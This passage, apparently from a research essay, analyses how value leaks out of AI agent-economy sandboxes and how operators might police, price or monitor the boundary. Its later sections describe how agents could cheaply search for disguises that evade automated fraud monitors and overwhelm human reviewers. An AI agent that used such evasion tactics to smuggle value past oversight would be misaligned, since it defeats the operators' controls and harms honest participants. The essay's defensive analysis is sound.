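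An operator that plans to open the boundary should therefore tell everyone at the same time. It should also update any inside price it sets, because a fixed price gives early buyers the profit.

### Police, narrow the gap or sell passage

In the economy of 200 million dollars, the operator still checks only 10 million dollars' worth of deals, and 106 million dollars leaks out. The operator can stop the leak in three ways.

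Policing would mean checking about 26 million dollars' worth of deals. Checking them keeps the boundary closed, which suits a sandbox built to test agents or contain their mistakes, but it also delays honest trades and exposes what people are buying. To limit this exposure, *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets an agent prove a fact, such as having enough money, without revealing anything else. These proofs can also make it hard to link one agent's deals together, which protects honest users but hides the pattern of suspicious deals that an inspector needs.

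Policing the movement of credits across the boundary may also contain less risk than it appears to. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models failures that spread among agents built on the same underlying AI model. Dividing the agents into separate groups affects how far a failure spreads, but the underlying risk remains as long as they share the same weakness. If banks outside the sandbox use the same model as agents inside it, both could fail together even if no credits ever crossed the boundary.

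To narrow the gap enough, the operator would have to raise the value of an extra credit inside the sandbox from 70 to 83 cents. It could issue fewer credits, but agents would then have less to bargain with. It could add services that people want, but many of those, such as hotel rooms, come from the human economy, and each one connects the sandbox more closely to that economy. If every user starts with equal credits, making credits more useful also makes votes and priority more valuable to buy.

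To sell passage, the operator would have to buy any number of credits for at least 83 cents each. It could resell them for up to 91 cents and spend the difference on inspections. But far more value may leave legally than ever leaked, and in a panic all owners will want to sell at once. If they held 50 million credits, the operator would need 41.5 million dollars to buy them all at 83 cents each.

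Li and colleagues propose a tradable coin that people could create and redeem according to an index of computing prices. They warn that corrupting the index's data would affect the value of every coin in circulation. A legal gateway can therefore become a target, and an attack on it could put much more value at risk than any single illegal deal.

Banning the sale of credits may also fail if agents can sell what credits buy. Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, model workers who buy AI tokens, turn them into output and pass it off as their own. If workers can also sell output on the side, the price of a token can't fall below the price of the output it produces, because anyone could then buy tokens, convert them and sell the output at a profit. An agent with surplus credits could likewise spend them on computing, write a report and sell it to an outside client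 for dollars. The operator would have to monitor everything agents make, or accept that the value of credits can leave this way.

The choice should depend on the sandbox's purpose. A test market gains little from outside sales and can stay small enough to police. A commercial market would do better to sell passage. Its fee should rise when many people want to leave, because a fixed quota becomes too tight as the market grows. The hardest case is a market that gives people equal influence. Selling passage there would legalise the purchases of influence that the equality rule is meant to prevent, so the operator can only police transfers or limit what credits can decide.

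### Early signs in the data

| What to watch | Possible sign of leakage | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Outside price of credits | It stays well above what owners would accept inside | People expect the boundary to open |
| Payments for data and advice | They grow faster than payments for metered computing | Agents are doing more research |
| Delivery records | Buyers never open files they have paid for | Careless agents buy too much |
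| Legal conversions | Many accounts convert exactly the monthly limit | Honest owners have surplus credits |

Each sign has an innocent explanation, so an operator should compare owners, much as Fisman and Wei compared products with different tariffs. Careless agents should leave files unopened just as often whether or not their owners have credits to spare. If unopened purchases rise with the size of an owner's surplus, the owner is probably selling credits. Tracking this relationship over time would show leakage growing before it affected the total number of payments.

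Researchers' tests for fake volume would miss this kind of deal. Ling and colleagues explain that round amounts, high frequency and regular timing are weak evidence of fake volume among agents, because honest agents also make automatic payments of identical size. Their main test is whether money leaves the accounts the payer controls. In a sham purchase of a dataset, the credits go to an independent buyer and never come back, so the deal looks like genuine trade. The operator would detect it only by also checking whether the dataset had any use.

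Economists need to check the quality of what is sold before comparing prices, just as they adjust drug prices for purity. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) compared relays that resell access to AI models with the official service. It found different behaviour in seven of ten relays that charged low prices, and in two of ten that charged the same as the official service or more. Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests, and bills are often based on that count. An advertised discount may therefore reflect a cheaper model or an inflated bill, in which case it is not evidence of how easy the boundary is to cross.

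### Where the prediction could fail

In the model, growth has its strongest effect when the number of checks is fixed, but software can check every transaction. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes automatic overseers that watch the market in real time, a second automatic layer that freezes suspicious deals, and human reviewers for the hardest cases. If such a system caught 15 per cent of illegal deals however large the economy grew, leakage in the example would stop and not return. This is a serious objection to the prediction, because detection would not have to be near-perfect.

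The bottleneck may reappear among the human reviewers. If agents make a million honest deals a day and the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, it raises 10,000 false alarms. Reviewers who can handle 500 cases a day see at most one in twenty. If the economy doubles, the same reviewers see at most one in forty. The operator could let the software punish people without review, but if it confiscated the credits and added an equal fine, honest traders would lose about 2 per cent of the value of their deals on average. Detection by software may also fail suddenly, because once one person finds a disguise that works, others can copy it exactly.

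Agents may find such disguises faster than people can. A penalty proportional to the deal's value makes the search cheap. An agent could try 1,000 disguises on one-dollar deals, lose every deal, pay a one-dollar fine on each, and be out only 2,000 dollars. If the next disguise works, a 100,000-dollar deal at a price gap of 30 per cent earns up to 30,000 dollars. A flat fee for each offence would make the search expensive, but on its own it would hardly deter a large deal. An operator needs both kinds of penalty, and identities that offenders cannot easily replace.

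Faster searching would also lower *k*, since later entrants could find better disguises. Halving *k* to 0.175 doubles the leakage share to 40 per cent. The operator's agents can search for the same disguises to block them, so it is not clear whether faster searching would help smugglers or the operator more.

The most basic problem is a lack of data. Payments through x402 are mostly in dollar tokens, so there is no separate inside currency and no price gap to observe. No 2026 paper on arXiv, the main repository for AI research, appears to model or simulate value leaking out of an agent economy against its rules, though work published elsewhere may. The closest models cover theft by agents, failures inside a market or the spread of shocks.

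The nearest measurement of leakage comes from Zhang and colleagues' study of shadow APIs. Among papers from two AI conferences in 2024, they found 92 projects that used language models through an online service, and 21 of them (23 per cent) used at least one unofficial reseller. This resembles a leakage share, but it counts projects rather than money, and it covers researchers, many of them in China, where several developers do not sell access. It is also a single snapshot, so it does not measure growth. Four of the 17 resellers had closed by the time the study appeared, so some of these routes do not last long.

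A simulation could test the prediction. Researchers could take a town like the one Regmi and colleagues built, add outside buyers for its currency and forbid sales to them. They could then double the number of agents and compare two runs, one with the same number of inspections as before and one with twice as many. If the leakage share rose only in the first run, the model would have passed its first test. If it rose in both, something about size itself, such as having more partners to choose from, would be making the boundary easier to cross.
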